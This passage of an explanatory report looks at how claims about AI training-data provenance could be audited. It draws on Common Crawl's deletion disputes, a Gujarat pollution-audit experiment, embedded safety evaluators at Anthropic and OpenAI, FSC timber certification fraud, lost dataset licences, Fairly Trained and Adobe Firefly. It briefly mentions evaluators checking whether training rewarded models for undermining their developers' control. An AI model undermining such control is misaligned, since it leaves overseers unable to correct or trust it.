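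Whether the statement was false depends partly on what "behind a paywall" means. Many news sites send the whole article to every visitor's browser, along with code that hides the text from people who haven't subscribed. A crawler that doesn't run the code receives the full article without a password or any trickery. Its operator could say that it never went behind a paywall, though a publisher that sells subscriptions would find this absurd.

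More seriously, Reisner wrote that the foundation appeared to be lying to publishers and "masking the actual contents of its archives", in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*. Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, called the allegation of lying untrue and said the article misrepresented how the organisation works.

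The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and Reisner found many of them still in the archive more than two years later. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports the foundation's response that it has always made the changes publishers requested "to the extent technically possible". With that qualification, the statement would be true even if very little was possible. In November 2023, a Times spokesperson said Common Crawl had complied. After hearing what Reisner found, the same spokesperson said the newspaper understood that Common Crawl had deleted the majority of its content.

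The Times was in a far better position to check than most rights holders. It knew its own articles, it had lawyers, and anyone can download the archive for free. Yet it seems to have taken Common Crawl's word for two years. A poet who asks Common Crawl to remove her website is unlikely to do better. Deletion also would not remove the copies that developers had already downloaded. The AI Accountability Lab found that developers' European summaries rarely explain what the developers do when one of their public sources is taken down.

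Auditors could also examine dataset hosts such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a dataset and pick its licence from a menu. The host can inspect the files, but it usually can't know how the uploader got them, so the licence label has the same weakness as an ITSCI tag. Companies that sell data, or pay people to write it, have better evidence, because they hold contracts and invoices that the developer didn't write. An auditor could ask a vendor to prove that it had the right to sell a collection of photographs.

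None of these intermediaries is a chokepoint like a smelter, though, because developers can go around them. A phone maker can't get newly mined tantalum that no smelter has processed, but a developer can run its own crawler or download a pirate library. Even if auditors approved every vendor, every host and Common Crawl, they would have verified many inclusion claims but still couldn't confirm that the developer used no pirated books. All of a model's training data does pass through the developer's own storage, so an auditor has to work there to test an exclusion claim. The developer would normally choose and pay that auditor.

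### Who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this arrangement matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions to air and water, and reported to the regulator.

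The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing a false report could lose its licence. But everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable, and low fees may explain why. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one for a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were very likely not taking the measurements.

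The researchers studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
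- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen. This gave the researchers two readings of the same chimney or drainpipe, one from the plant's auditor and one from an engineer with no reason to please the plant.

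At the ordinary plants, auditors reported only 7 percent of readings for particles in boiler smoke above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 percent above it. The auditors reported 73 percent of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the engineers found only 19 percent. A reading slightly below the limit keeps the plant out of trouble and draws less suspicion than a very low one. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

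Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution at plants it was assigned to than at plants that had hired it, so the drop can't be explained by better auditors joining the new system. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still put 39 percent of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat measurements.

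About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the other plants. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The difference also depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants outside the new system. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They give good reasons for not capping the readings, including those plants' long records of violations.

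The researchers introduced the new system as a package, so the effects of its parts are hard to separate. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers argue that most of the parts would be weak alone. Auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose them, and a plant could pay an assigned auditor on the side if nobody repeated the measurements.

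The regulator's power also mattered. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, so a bad report could close a factory. An honest report on training data would change a developer's behaviour much less if it had no consequences.

Repeating a fifth of the audit visits costs little for what it achieves. If each visit has a one-in-five chance of being repeated, an auditor who invents results for ten visits has an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them checked. A regulator could do the same with training data by sending a second team to draw its own sample from the developer's storage and comparing the results. This would catch a lazy or friendly auditor. But moving pirated books to another server is easier than hiding a chimney, and a second team wouldn't catch a developer that had done so before either team arrived.

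### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two leading developers let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. These evaluators study whether models are safe, not where the training data came from, but the terms they work under show what a developer might offer a data auditor.

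| | Ordinary plants in Gujarat | Plants under the new system | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | No fee, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Who gets the findings? | The regulator | The regulator | The public, after Anthropic's redactions | The public, after any redactions by OpenAI |

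These arrangements handle payment better than ordinary auditing does, because an unpaid evaluator doesn't risk losing a fee by writing a harsh report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no money for its first assessment, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms.

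METR can still lose its access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify them. These objections are fair, but he was writing in September, and METR has since published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic.

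*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a public statement whose wording outsiders couldn't check. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of its report, the company put its central estimate just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure might exceed two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators. The public sentence was true, but most readers would have imagined a number well below 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

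A similar team could expose a misleading statement about customer data or licensed books by comparing it with the developer's internal records. The main obstacle is the developer's control over publication. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that the evidence was missing.

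This might be enough to verify a claim about training data. A novelist doesn't need to see a developer's files if an evaluator she trusts has searched them and can publish a yes or no answer. But Anthropic lists training information as too commercially sensitive to publish, and OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information, which includes the name of a pirated collection. The right to disclose that a redaction affected the conclusions would at least let the evaluator warn readers that something was missing, and an ordinary exclusion claim doesn't include such a warning.

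OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom than Anthropic's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. It will have six weeks, a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's internal tests, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

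The limits on talking to staff would be especially damaging in an audit of training data, because the engineer who downloaded a dataset may be the only person who knows where it came from. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement, and Apollo has already used that freedom. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so far that Apollo won't be able to reach an answer.

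Some of these evaluators will look at training data. OpenAI lists it among the resources it may share, and Apollo is to receive the data relevant to whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers' control. Apollo could read thousands of documents for that purpose without checking whether anyone had paid for them. Checking provenance as well would require little new access, but OpenAI would have to agree to it, and a finding that it had used pirated books could cost it far more in court than a finding about a model's behaviour.

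Illinois will add a legal duty to the existing voluntary arrangements in 2028, when it begins requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The firm Morrison Foerster describes the law as the first of its kind in any American state. The law is about safety, so it may do little for authors directly. If developers can choose and pay their auditors, the evidence from Gujarat suggests that the reports will be too favorable. Illinois could reduce that risk by assigning auditors at random from an approved list, paying them from a fund that all the developers contribute to, and sending a second team to repeat part of the work. Large audits of AI companies need rare skills, though, so the list might contain only a few firms.

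## Chain-of-custody certification for timber and food

Sellers of timber and food may use a certification scheme's label only if they can connect the product to a forest, farm or fishery that meets the scheme's standard. This rule is stricter than the one for tin, which manufacturers may use even if they can't trace it, as long as they report that they tried. Shoppers can't check a product's origin themselves, since a plank from a well-managed forest looks like any other plank. The schemes therefore rely on custody records and on auditors, whom the certified companies usually choose and pay.

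### One flour mill, five custody models

What a label tells a buyer depends on whether anyone mixed the certified material with the ordinary kind. BSI (2020), the British standards body, lists five models of custody, from strongest to weakest:

- Identity preserved: companies keep material from a single origin apart from everything else until the final sale.
- Segregation: companies may combine certified material from several origins, but they keep ordinary material out.
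- Controlled blending: companies mix certified and ordinary material in a known proportion.
- Mass balance: companies mix the two and keep accounts, so that they don't sell more as certified than they bought.
- Book and claim: certified producers sell certificates separately from the goods, so the holder of a certificate may never touch certified material.

The last model suits goods that nobody can keep apart. ISO's *Chain of custody*, an international standard, gives electricity grids as an example.

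The table shows what a hypothetical flour mill could honestly claim under each model. The mill buys 100 tonnes of certified wheat and 900 tonnes of ordinary wheat, and gets 80 tonnes of flour from every 100 tonnes of wheat.

| Model | What the mill does | What it may say |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Buys all its certified wheat from one farm and grinds it separately | "This flour comes from Hill Farm", on 80 tonnes |
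| Segregation | Buys certified wheat from several farms and grinds it separately | "All the wheat in this flour is certified", on 80 tonnes |
| Controlled blending | Mixes all the wheat evenly | "10% of the wheat in this flour is certified", on 800 tonnes |
| Mass balance | Mixes the wheat and keeps accounts | "We bought enough certified wheat to make this flour", on 80 tonnes |
| Book and claim | Buys certificates for 100 tonnes and grinds any wheat it likes | "We paid to support 100 tonnes of certified wheat" |

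Under mass balance, a bag carrying the claim might contain 10 percent certified flour, or none. ISO's final draft standard for this model, *Chain of custody* (2025), tells companies to avoid double counting, so the mill couldn't repeat its claim on the other 720 tonnes. ISEAL's *Chain of custody models and definitions* (2016), a guide for sustainability schemes, also describes mass balance across a group of sites. A company with two mills could then receive certified wheat at one and sell "certified" flour from the other.

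Mass balance doesn't mislead shoppers as long as the company explains it. It spares small farmers and mills the cost of separate silos, and shoppers who buy certified flour still help bring more land under certification. They can't rely on the label to avoid a particular pesticide, though, because the flour in the bag may have come from any field.

The same distinction applies to a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them licensed. Under controlled blending, the developer could say that 10 percent of its training data is licensed, and a buyer could compare that figure with a rival's. Under mass balance, it could train ten models on the same mixture and sell one of them as "licensed", although that model had also learned from the scraped text. Under book and claim, it could pay publishers for a trillion tokens, train on none of them, and still advertise its support for journalism.

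Of the custody models, only segregation and the stricter identity preservation can support a claim such as "contains no unlicensed text". A mill can segregate batches by cleaning its rollers between them, but a developer can't keep licensed and unlicensed text separate inside one AI model, because every training document adjusts the same parameters. The developer would have to train a separate model on only the licensed text, and keep scraped text out of the fine-tuning too. A regulator could make the word "licensed" much more informative by requiring any developer that uses it to name the custody model behind it.

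### How the Forest Stewardship Council checks timber

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) runs the world's largest green label for timber. *FSC General Assembly 2025* (Robinson, 2025) reports more than 160 million hectares of FSC-certified forest. Forest managers hold one kind of certificate, and the sawmills, factories and traders that buy the wood and sell it on as certified hold another, called a chain-of-custody certificate. If one owner in the chain has no certificate, the next owner can't sell the wood as certified.

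Every certified company keeps records of its purchases and sales, and an outside auditor reviews its invoices once a year. But the companies don't report their volumes to FSC, as Mongabay's *FSC to vote on new traceability rules amid fraud allegations* (2025) explains, and nobody routinely compares one company's records with those of its trading partners. A trader could therefore buy 100 cubic metres of certified plywood, sell 500 as certified, and show its auditor sales invoices for only 100. The customers who bought the other 400 would show genuine invoices to their own auditors, and every company would pass its audit.

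A visit to the timber trader's warehouse might not help. Traders may lawfully sell ordinary wood alongside certified wood, so an extra 400 cubic metres in the yard does not prove wrongdoing. A surplus at a smelter is suspicious because all the metal there has to match the smelter's declared purchases.

Nobody knows how common this fraud is. Phil Guillery, FSC's integrity director from 2011 to 2021, told Preferred by Nature, a nonprofit that audits companies for FSC, that false claims were systemic. He thinks 20 to 30 percent of claims were false in his time. A current FSC official told Mongabay anonymously that the true share is probably higher. Earthsight, a British group that investigates environmental crime, estimates the fraud at $10 billion to $30 billion a year. Three of its example cases total $250 million, so the estimate probably rests largely on extrapolation. FSC (2025) replied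 to its critics that claims of widespread fraud rely on outdated information and lack verified evidence.

Earthsight also notes that since 2022, when Russia and Belarus left the scheme, the area of certified forest has fallen by 30 percent while the number of companies licensed to handle FSC wood has risen by 37 percent. The number of companies per certified hectare has therefore almost doubled. This may suggest that more wood is being sold as certified than certified forests supply, but a company may also get a certificate in the hope of winning customers and then trade very little certified wood. FSC attributes the growth to demand. It doesn't collect data on the volumes traded, which would settle the question.

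### Asking the buyer what the seller sold

FSC sometimes compares companies' records, a process it calls transaction verification. Its partner Assurance Services International (ASI), which also audits certification bodies, picks a product and collects purchase and sales figures from the companies along the chain. PAPNews' *New investigation into certified takeaway food container supply chains* describes one such check, which required 710 certificate holders to submit six months of transactions.

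Comparing sellers' records with buyers' works because a seller that has passed off ordinary wood as certified wants to hide the sale from its auditor, while the buyer needs a record of it to justify its own label. FSC's *Final results of the birch plywood supply chain investigation* (2025) reports that a Turkish company, Petek, declared no FSC sales from 2021 to 2023, but three of its customers reported buying certified plywood from it. Another company had sold more certified plywood than its stock could account for. FSC blocked both companies and two others.

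These results took about two years to get. Peter Feilberg, the head of Preferred by Nature, told Mongabay that the checks rely on tracking down paper records, cover a very small share of the trade, and end long after the products have reached consumers. Some companies in the plywood investigation gave up their certificates before ASI could finish tracing the wood, and others didn't cooperate.

FSC has since found a cheaper way to check companies' reports against their customers' records. Since January 2026, its public database has been able to show which companies told their auditors that they had made no FSC sales. A furniture maker with certified invoices from one of those companies can see that something is wrong. The same idea could work for licensed training data. If a developer that claimed to have bought no book collections had to say so publicly, a vendor that had sold it one could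 contradict it, though a confidentiality clause in the contract might prevent this.

A cross-check can still fail if both parties hide the sale. FSC's *Results of the Eurasia birch wood panel investigation* found no evidence that certified companies had bought wood from Russian firms after FSC withdrew from Russia in April 2022. But a company that smuggled Russian wood would be unlikely to have declared the purchase.

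### What a laboratory can add

Laboratory tests can check where wood came from without relying on anyone's declarations. The balance of isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the same element) in wood varies with where the tree grew, so a laboratory can compare a sample with reference wood from the country on the label.

World Forest ID, an organisation that FSC helped to establish, published results for 52 samples of certified timber in April 2025. Earthsight's *Fraud at FSC Briefing* (2025) reports that 46 percent of them had false claims of origin. Some of the samples had a certificate from PEFC, a rival scheme, so Earthsight calculated that between 36 and 55 percent of the FSC samples were false. It assumed 44 FSC samples, but the published share of 88 percent implies 46, which gives a range of 39 to 52 percent. Either range is alarming, but neither can be applied to all FSC products.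 According to Mongabay, the false samples were birch, which suppliers had a strong reason to mislabel after the EU banned imports of Russian birch.

The tests also can't detect every false claim. If a trader substitutes uncertified Latvian birch for certified Latvian birch, the isotopes will match. FSC certifies forest management, which leaves no chemical trace in the wood. Tests on food have similar limits. DNA can show that a fillet sold as cod is a different species, but not whether a cod was caught by a certified boat or an uncertified one fishing the same stock. A laboratory can test organic grain for pesticide residues, but a clean sample doesn't prove that the farmer followed the rules.

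A licensed copy of a novel and a pirated copy can contain exactly the same words, so a test that shows a model has learned from the novel doesn't show whether the developer paid for it. Similarly, testing timber may not show how the forest it came from was managed.

### Two of Earthsight's investigations

For Earthsight's *Blood-stained birch*, published in January 2025, investigators posed as buyers of Russian plywood, which the EU had banned after the invasion of Ukraine. A saleswoman at the Chinese manufacturer Tianma Lvjian offered them some, with documents stating that the birch had grown in China. The company denied the allegations and said it sold its Russian plywood only outside the EU.

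A Spanish wholesaler, Forest Trafic, had received 56 containers of plywood from Tianma in four months. Earthsight had no evidence that Forest Trafic knew of any fraud. When Earthsight asked about Tianma, the wholesaler produced Tianma's FSC certificate and said that organisations such as FSC audited Tianma's information every year. It admitted that this didn't rule out fraud. For a buyer in this position, a certificate can be worse than no certificate, because it gives the buyer a reason to stop asking questions. One of the four companies that FSC blocked in October 2025 was called Tianma Lvjian Nantong Wood Structure Technology. It may be the same company or a related one, but FSC had started that investigation in 2023, so the block wasn't due to Earthsight alone.

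The second case concerns Samise, one of Brazil's biggest logging firms, which cuts timber in a national forest in the Amazon. According to Earthsight's *Watch your step! The Dutch decking built with suspect Amazon timber*, the federal agency that manages the forest banned all Samise's activities in May 2023. Inspectors had found tampered identification tags at its port and its logs on a neighbouring farm without transport permits. Eleven days later, Samise moved 3,800 cubic metres of timber to a sawmill that exports to Europe.

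Samise's FSC certificate stayed valid throughout the 39-day ban. Imaflora, which had certified Samise, said it didn't learn of the problems until another agency suspended the company at the end of July. FSC told Earthsight in its *Company Response* (2026) that no specific rule requires a certified company to report such a suspension to its certifier, and that certifiers assess companies through audits. With annual audits, a 39-day ban can easily begin and end between two visits.

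A DNA test helped Samise get the ban lifted. A laboratory called Genoma A compared wood from the farm with logs and stumps from Samise's concession, and concluded that the farm's wood came from different trees. A judge accepted Samise's decision to commission the test as a sign of good faith. Earthsight found that Genoma A belonged to a firm whose co-owner also owned Samise. The result may be correct, and Samise stands by it, but the test was far less independent than it looked. Random assignment and repeat measurements dealt with this problem in Gujarat, but nobody appears to have repeated Samise's test.

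A week after the ruling, inspectors caught Samise employees sanding the numbers off logs and replacing them. They suspected tampering with more than 600 logs. Samise denied it, saying the weather had worn the markings away. In September 2025 a court convicted the company in one of two criminal cases, reasoning that timber without proper identification should count as illegal because nobody can guarantee where it came from.

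This is the opposite of the conflict-minerals rule, which lets companies report that they could not determine the origin. A similar presumption for training data would treat any recently collected document without a record of its source as unlicensed, so a developer with bad data would not benefit from failing to keep records.

Imaflora suspended the certificate four times before ending it in March 2026, on the day Earthsight shared its findings. Imaflora called the timing a coincidence. Shipment records show that during two of the suspensions, the sawmill exported Samise timber, some of it marked as FSC, to Dutch importers. Earthsight suggests that companies may have traded the timber as certified without the right to, though the sawmill could have bought some of the wood while the certificate was still valid.

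In June 2026, FSC (2026) announced that it had asked ASI to investigate a recent report about certificate holders' duty to report and certifiers' diligence. FSC didn't name the report, but the description fits Earthsight's. It defended its system as the product of years of work, but accepted that all certification systems have limitations.

Earthsight argues that FSC generally acts only after outsiders have found the fraud. By its count, third parties apparently triggered nine of the ten cases that FSC had confirmed as fraud on its website since 2017. FSC's best counterexample is paulownia, a light wood used in snowboards. FSC says it uncovered false claims in that trade in 2020 and the next year banned companies from selling paulownia as certified unless they could trace it to a particular forest. When ASI checked again in 2022, it found only one company making false claims. This suggests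 that strict tracing can work, at least for a minor species.

### A shared ledger

In October 2025 FSC's members passed Motion 30, a proposal to work towards tracking volumes across the whole system (FSC, 2025). Kingfisher, a British retailer, proposed it, and the conservation group WWF seconded it. Every certified company would report the species and volume of each sale online, and the buyer would confirm it in what Robinson calls a "digital handshake". If a trader had bought 100 cubic metres of certified plywood, the system could refuse to record a sale of 500.

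FSC's members have approved an assessment of the system's costs and effects, followed by a roadmap with a target date of 2030, but they haven't yet agreed to build it. The version Mongabay saw before the meeting left adoption to another vote in 2028. FSC's corporate members, who vote as a separate chamber and can block a motion, had rejected similar measures before. WWF's Jason Grant defended the slow pace, saying that the system would impose costs on every certificate holder and that rushing could break it.

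A ledger also can't correct a false first entry. In its report on Samise, Earthsight cites a warning from a European Commission expert group that Brazilian logging plans sometimes include trees that don't exist. The logger can then cut real trees elsewhere and sell them using the paperwork for the nonexistent ones. Every later transaction would balance, just as a smelter's books can balance when the bags of ore have the wrong tags.

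### Why training data doesn't balance

Volume accounting works for timber because the same plank can't be in two places. If a trader bought 100 cubic metres and sold 500, the other 400 must have come from another source. But training data can be copied, so a publisher can license its archive to twenty developers and still have all of it. A developer that licensed a book for one model can breach its contract by training ten more on the same file, and the totals will still add up.

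Data can also shrink for innocent reasons. Developers remove duplicates, so a collection of 12 trillion tokens might become 8 trillion before training begins. If the collection contained both a licensed and a pirated copy of a novel, only one would remain. The developer could then say the remaining copy was the licensed one, and nobody could tell from the text whether this was true.

The amount of data can also grow. A language model can paraphrase a pirated novel until no sentence of the original is left, or write a thousand new stories based on it, whereas a mill can't make more flour than its wheat yields. This weakens the token count proposed in the previous section, because a developer could say that its own models wrote any surplus. To check that claim, the auditor would need those models' logs and a record of their training data, which might include synthetic data from still earlier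 models.

Comparing buyers' and sellers' records should work better for licensed data, because both parties keep the contract. An auditor could ask publishers what they sold and check whether the developer's list matches. Scraped data has no seller, but the website's owner may have server logs that show a crawler's visits. Those logs would be useful evidence if the site belongs to a newspaper, but the operators of a pirate library are unlikely to share theirs.

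Auditors would therefore need a record for each document or dataset, kept from the time it was collected. For many datasets, that record is already missing or wrong when the developer downloads them.

### Licences lost along the way

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers from MIT and elsewhere, audited more than 1,800 text datasets for fine-tuning, taken from 44 of the most widely used collections. MIT Sloan's *Bringing transparency to the data used to train artificial intelligence* reports that licence information was missing in more than 70 percent of cases and that more than 50 percent of licences were miscategorised.

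Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, explain that researchers often combine hundreds of datasets into one collection, and that information about where each part came from gets lost because there is no standard way to record it. For example, a university might release a set of questions and answers for non-commercial use only. Somebody else might then add it to a collection of 200 datasets and upload the whole collection under a licence that allows any use. A company that downloads the collection and honestly reports that licence would be wrong about the university's data.

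The researchers also traced the datasets back to their sources, with help from legal experts, and cut the share with no specified licence to 30 percent. Most of the missing licences could therefore be found. This makes it harder for a large developer to claim it doesn't know its datasets' licences, since academics recovered this information for datasets they hadn't made. But around 540 of the 1,800 datasets still had no known licence. The audit covered fine-tuning datasets, which people deliberately compile and publish. Pretraining data from a web crawl is probably worse documented, because the crawler collects pages from millions of owners who never filled in a licence field.

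The group turned its results into a free tool, the Data Provenance Explorer. Developers can use it to filter datasets by licence terms and to summarise each dataset's creators, sources and permitted uses. It helps developers that want to comply, but it doesn't show outsiders which datasets a developer chose.

Other tools attach the record to the work itself. C2PA, a standard designed by Adobe, Microsoft and dozens of other companies, embeds a file's history in images, video, audio and some documents in a way that makes tampering evident. Longpre and colleagues count it as one of several partial solutions, and in 2024 they found no complete system for tracking provenance. C2PA is also of little use for the plain text that developers extract from web pages, because extraction removes the embedded record.

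In 2025 a team of security researchers released software for signing AI models cryptographically, so that users can check who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) also propose that developers commit to their training data in a way that would let them later prove whether it included a given item (a later section covers such methods). Publishers may be slow to adopt these tools. Hugging Face already let them sign their uploads, but fewer than 2 percent of the models on the site used the feature. Signing a dataset also wouldn't show that it was properly licensed, because someone who uploads a pirated collection can sign it too.

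## Certified and licensed-only AI models

A few developers advertise that they had permission for all their training data. Some are certified by Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that Ed Newton-Rex founded after he quit as head of audio at Stability AI in November 2023 over the company's argument that it could lawfully train generative AI models on copyrighted work without asking. Others make the claim without certification. The best known is Adobe, which markets its Firefly image generator as trained on licensed and public-domain pictures.

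### What the badge requires

Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires every item of training data to be provided for training under contract by someone with the necessary rights, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. Developers that rely on fair use, the American copyright exception that many AI companies invoke, can't get the certification. Developers must also check their suppliers' rights and record which data went into each model. The scheme is closest to segregation among the custody models used for timber and flour.

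Developers applying to Fairly Trained answer written questions about their data and internal controls. Fairly Trained reviews the answers itself and does not visit the developers. "A lot of this is trust-based right now," Newton-Rex said in Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, adding that his organisation doesn't "dive into your systems". He thought this was adequate because companies that train without permission are quite open about it. That may have been true in early 2024, but companies will have more reason to lie on their applications as certification attracts more customers.

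In *A Q&A with AI regulator Ed Newton-Rex*, Aversano asked him how he knew what data the companies used, and he gave a slightly different answer: "They share their data with us confidentially." Both answers could be true if applicants send lists and contracts, or even files, without giving access to their servers. In that case the applicant still chooses what the reviewer sees.

Fairly Trained charges a company with revenue below $100,000 a $150 application fee, then $500 a year if it is certified. For companies with revenue above $10 million, the fees are $500 and $6,000. A small music start-up can afford this, but $650 won't pay for much checking. Fairly Trained also earns between four and thirteen times as much in the first year from an applicant it approves as from one it rejects. Like the polluting factories in Gujarat, the companies choose and pay whoever checks them. There is no sign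 that Fairly Trained has been lenient, and the sums are small. If all 13 companies on its current list paid the top rate, it would collect $78,000 a year.

Fairly Trained re-evaluates each certificate annually. Between reviews, it expects companies to report changes in their practices, according to its *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?*. It can also withdraw a certificate, without a refund, if new information emerges. Without inspections, that information would probably have to come from a former employee or a journalist.

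Fairly Trained announced 16 certified companies in 2024 and now lists 13. The missing three are Bria, whose European summary earned a B+ for transparency, and two audio companies, Jen and Kits AI. The list doesn't include reasons for their absence, so a buyer can't tell whether a company failed a review or stopped paying.

Eleven of the 13 make music or other sound, and one changes people's voices. The only language model is KL3M, from the legal technology company 273 Ventures. According to VentureBeat (2024), the company trained it on about 350 billion tokens from sources such as US government documents and old legal filings, which are in the public domain. Newton-Rex had earlier said he knew of no language model that could qualify. KL3M showed that one could, at least if it was small and built mainly for lawyers.

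No leading AI developer is on the list. A $6,000 fee can't be what keeps Google off it, so buyers here can safely treat a developer's absence as evidence that it wouldn't qualify. Newton-Rex himself says many of the largest companies wouldn't meet the standard.

### Whose consent counts

Fairly Trained defines consent more broadly than many artists would like. "Obtaining a license from an organisation that itself licenses from creators" is enough, and Fairly Trained gives record labels and stock image libraries as examples. A photographer who uploaded her pictures to a stock library in 2015 may never have thought about AI training. But if her contract lets the library license them for that purpose, a developer that pays the library has her consent under the standard, even if she objects.

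Fairly Trained accepts that creators disagree about this. It wanted to reward companies that license data at all first, and address questions such as opt-outs in later certificates. The definition also suits record labels and publishers, several of which publicly supported the launch, though Newton-Rex says nobody on either side funds the organisation.

The rule on synthetic data is much stricter. Any model that generated training data must itself meet the standard, so developers can't use an unlicensed model's output. The rule is hard to apply to a stock library that has no record of which generator made each picture. A developer that licensed the whole library would have to leave out every AI-generated image to be sure of complying.

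The standard also covers other companies' models that the applicant builds on. A start-up that fine-tunes a chatbot somebody else trained on scraped text can't get certified, even if it owns all the text it added. But a company can get a single model certified within a larger product. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* gives the example of an image generator made of three models, including a text encoder, which turns the user's prompt into numbers. The company could get the model that builds the picture certified and use an uncertified text encoder, as long as it told users which parts were uncertified. It could then truthfully say that its image model is certified, even though the text encoder might have been trained on millions of scraped captions.

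### Firefly and the pictures from Midjourney

Adobe launched Firefly in March 2023, and Dana Rao testified for the company at a Senate hearing that July. In his written answers after the hearing, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao* (Rao, 2023), he said twice that Adobe had trained the first Firefly model "only" on licensed images from its Adobe Stock photography collection. He added openly licensed and public-domain images in two other answers, so "only" was wrong, though the error was fairly harmless. He also suggested that disclosure laws should just ask developers to name their datasets or describe the types of data they used.

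Bloomberg Government reported in *Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training* (April 2024) that Adobe had also trained Firefly on AI-generated images, including some from rivals such as Midjourney, which was itself trained on pictures scraped from across the internet. According to Creative Bloq, Adobe said AI-generated images made up around 5 percent of the training data, which would be 10 million images in a set of 200 million.

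People had made these pictures with various generators and uploaded them to Adobe Stock, which had accepted AI images since 2022. Contributors had to label the images as AI-generated but didn't have to name the generator, as MarketBeat (2024) noted. The 5 percent therefore covers images from all generators, and Adobe may not know how much of it came from Midjourney.

Adobe could have left the images out because they were labeled. In a message quoted by iMore, an employee wrote that the images improved the training data and that "we decided to include this content for the commercially released version of Firefly". Rao had been describing the first model, so his answers about photography may have been accurate when he gave them. But under the kind of disclosure he proposed, Adobe could have described the later data as "licensed from Adobe Stock" without revealing that it included AI images.

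Adobe replied that all its stock images go through rigorous moderation to keep out trademarks, recognisable characters and artists' names. Several artists disputed this, because searches for their names on Adobe Stock had turned up AI-generated pictures. Adobe expanded its checks that summer and soon removed or reclassified more than 100,000 items, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Updates and Adobe’s Promises to Creators* (2024). The earlier moderation had evidently missed a lot. Even a thorough check for trademarks can't show whose drawings an image generator learned from.

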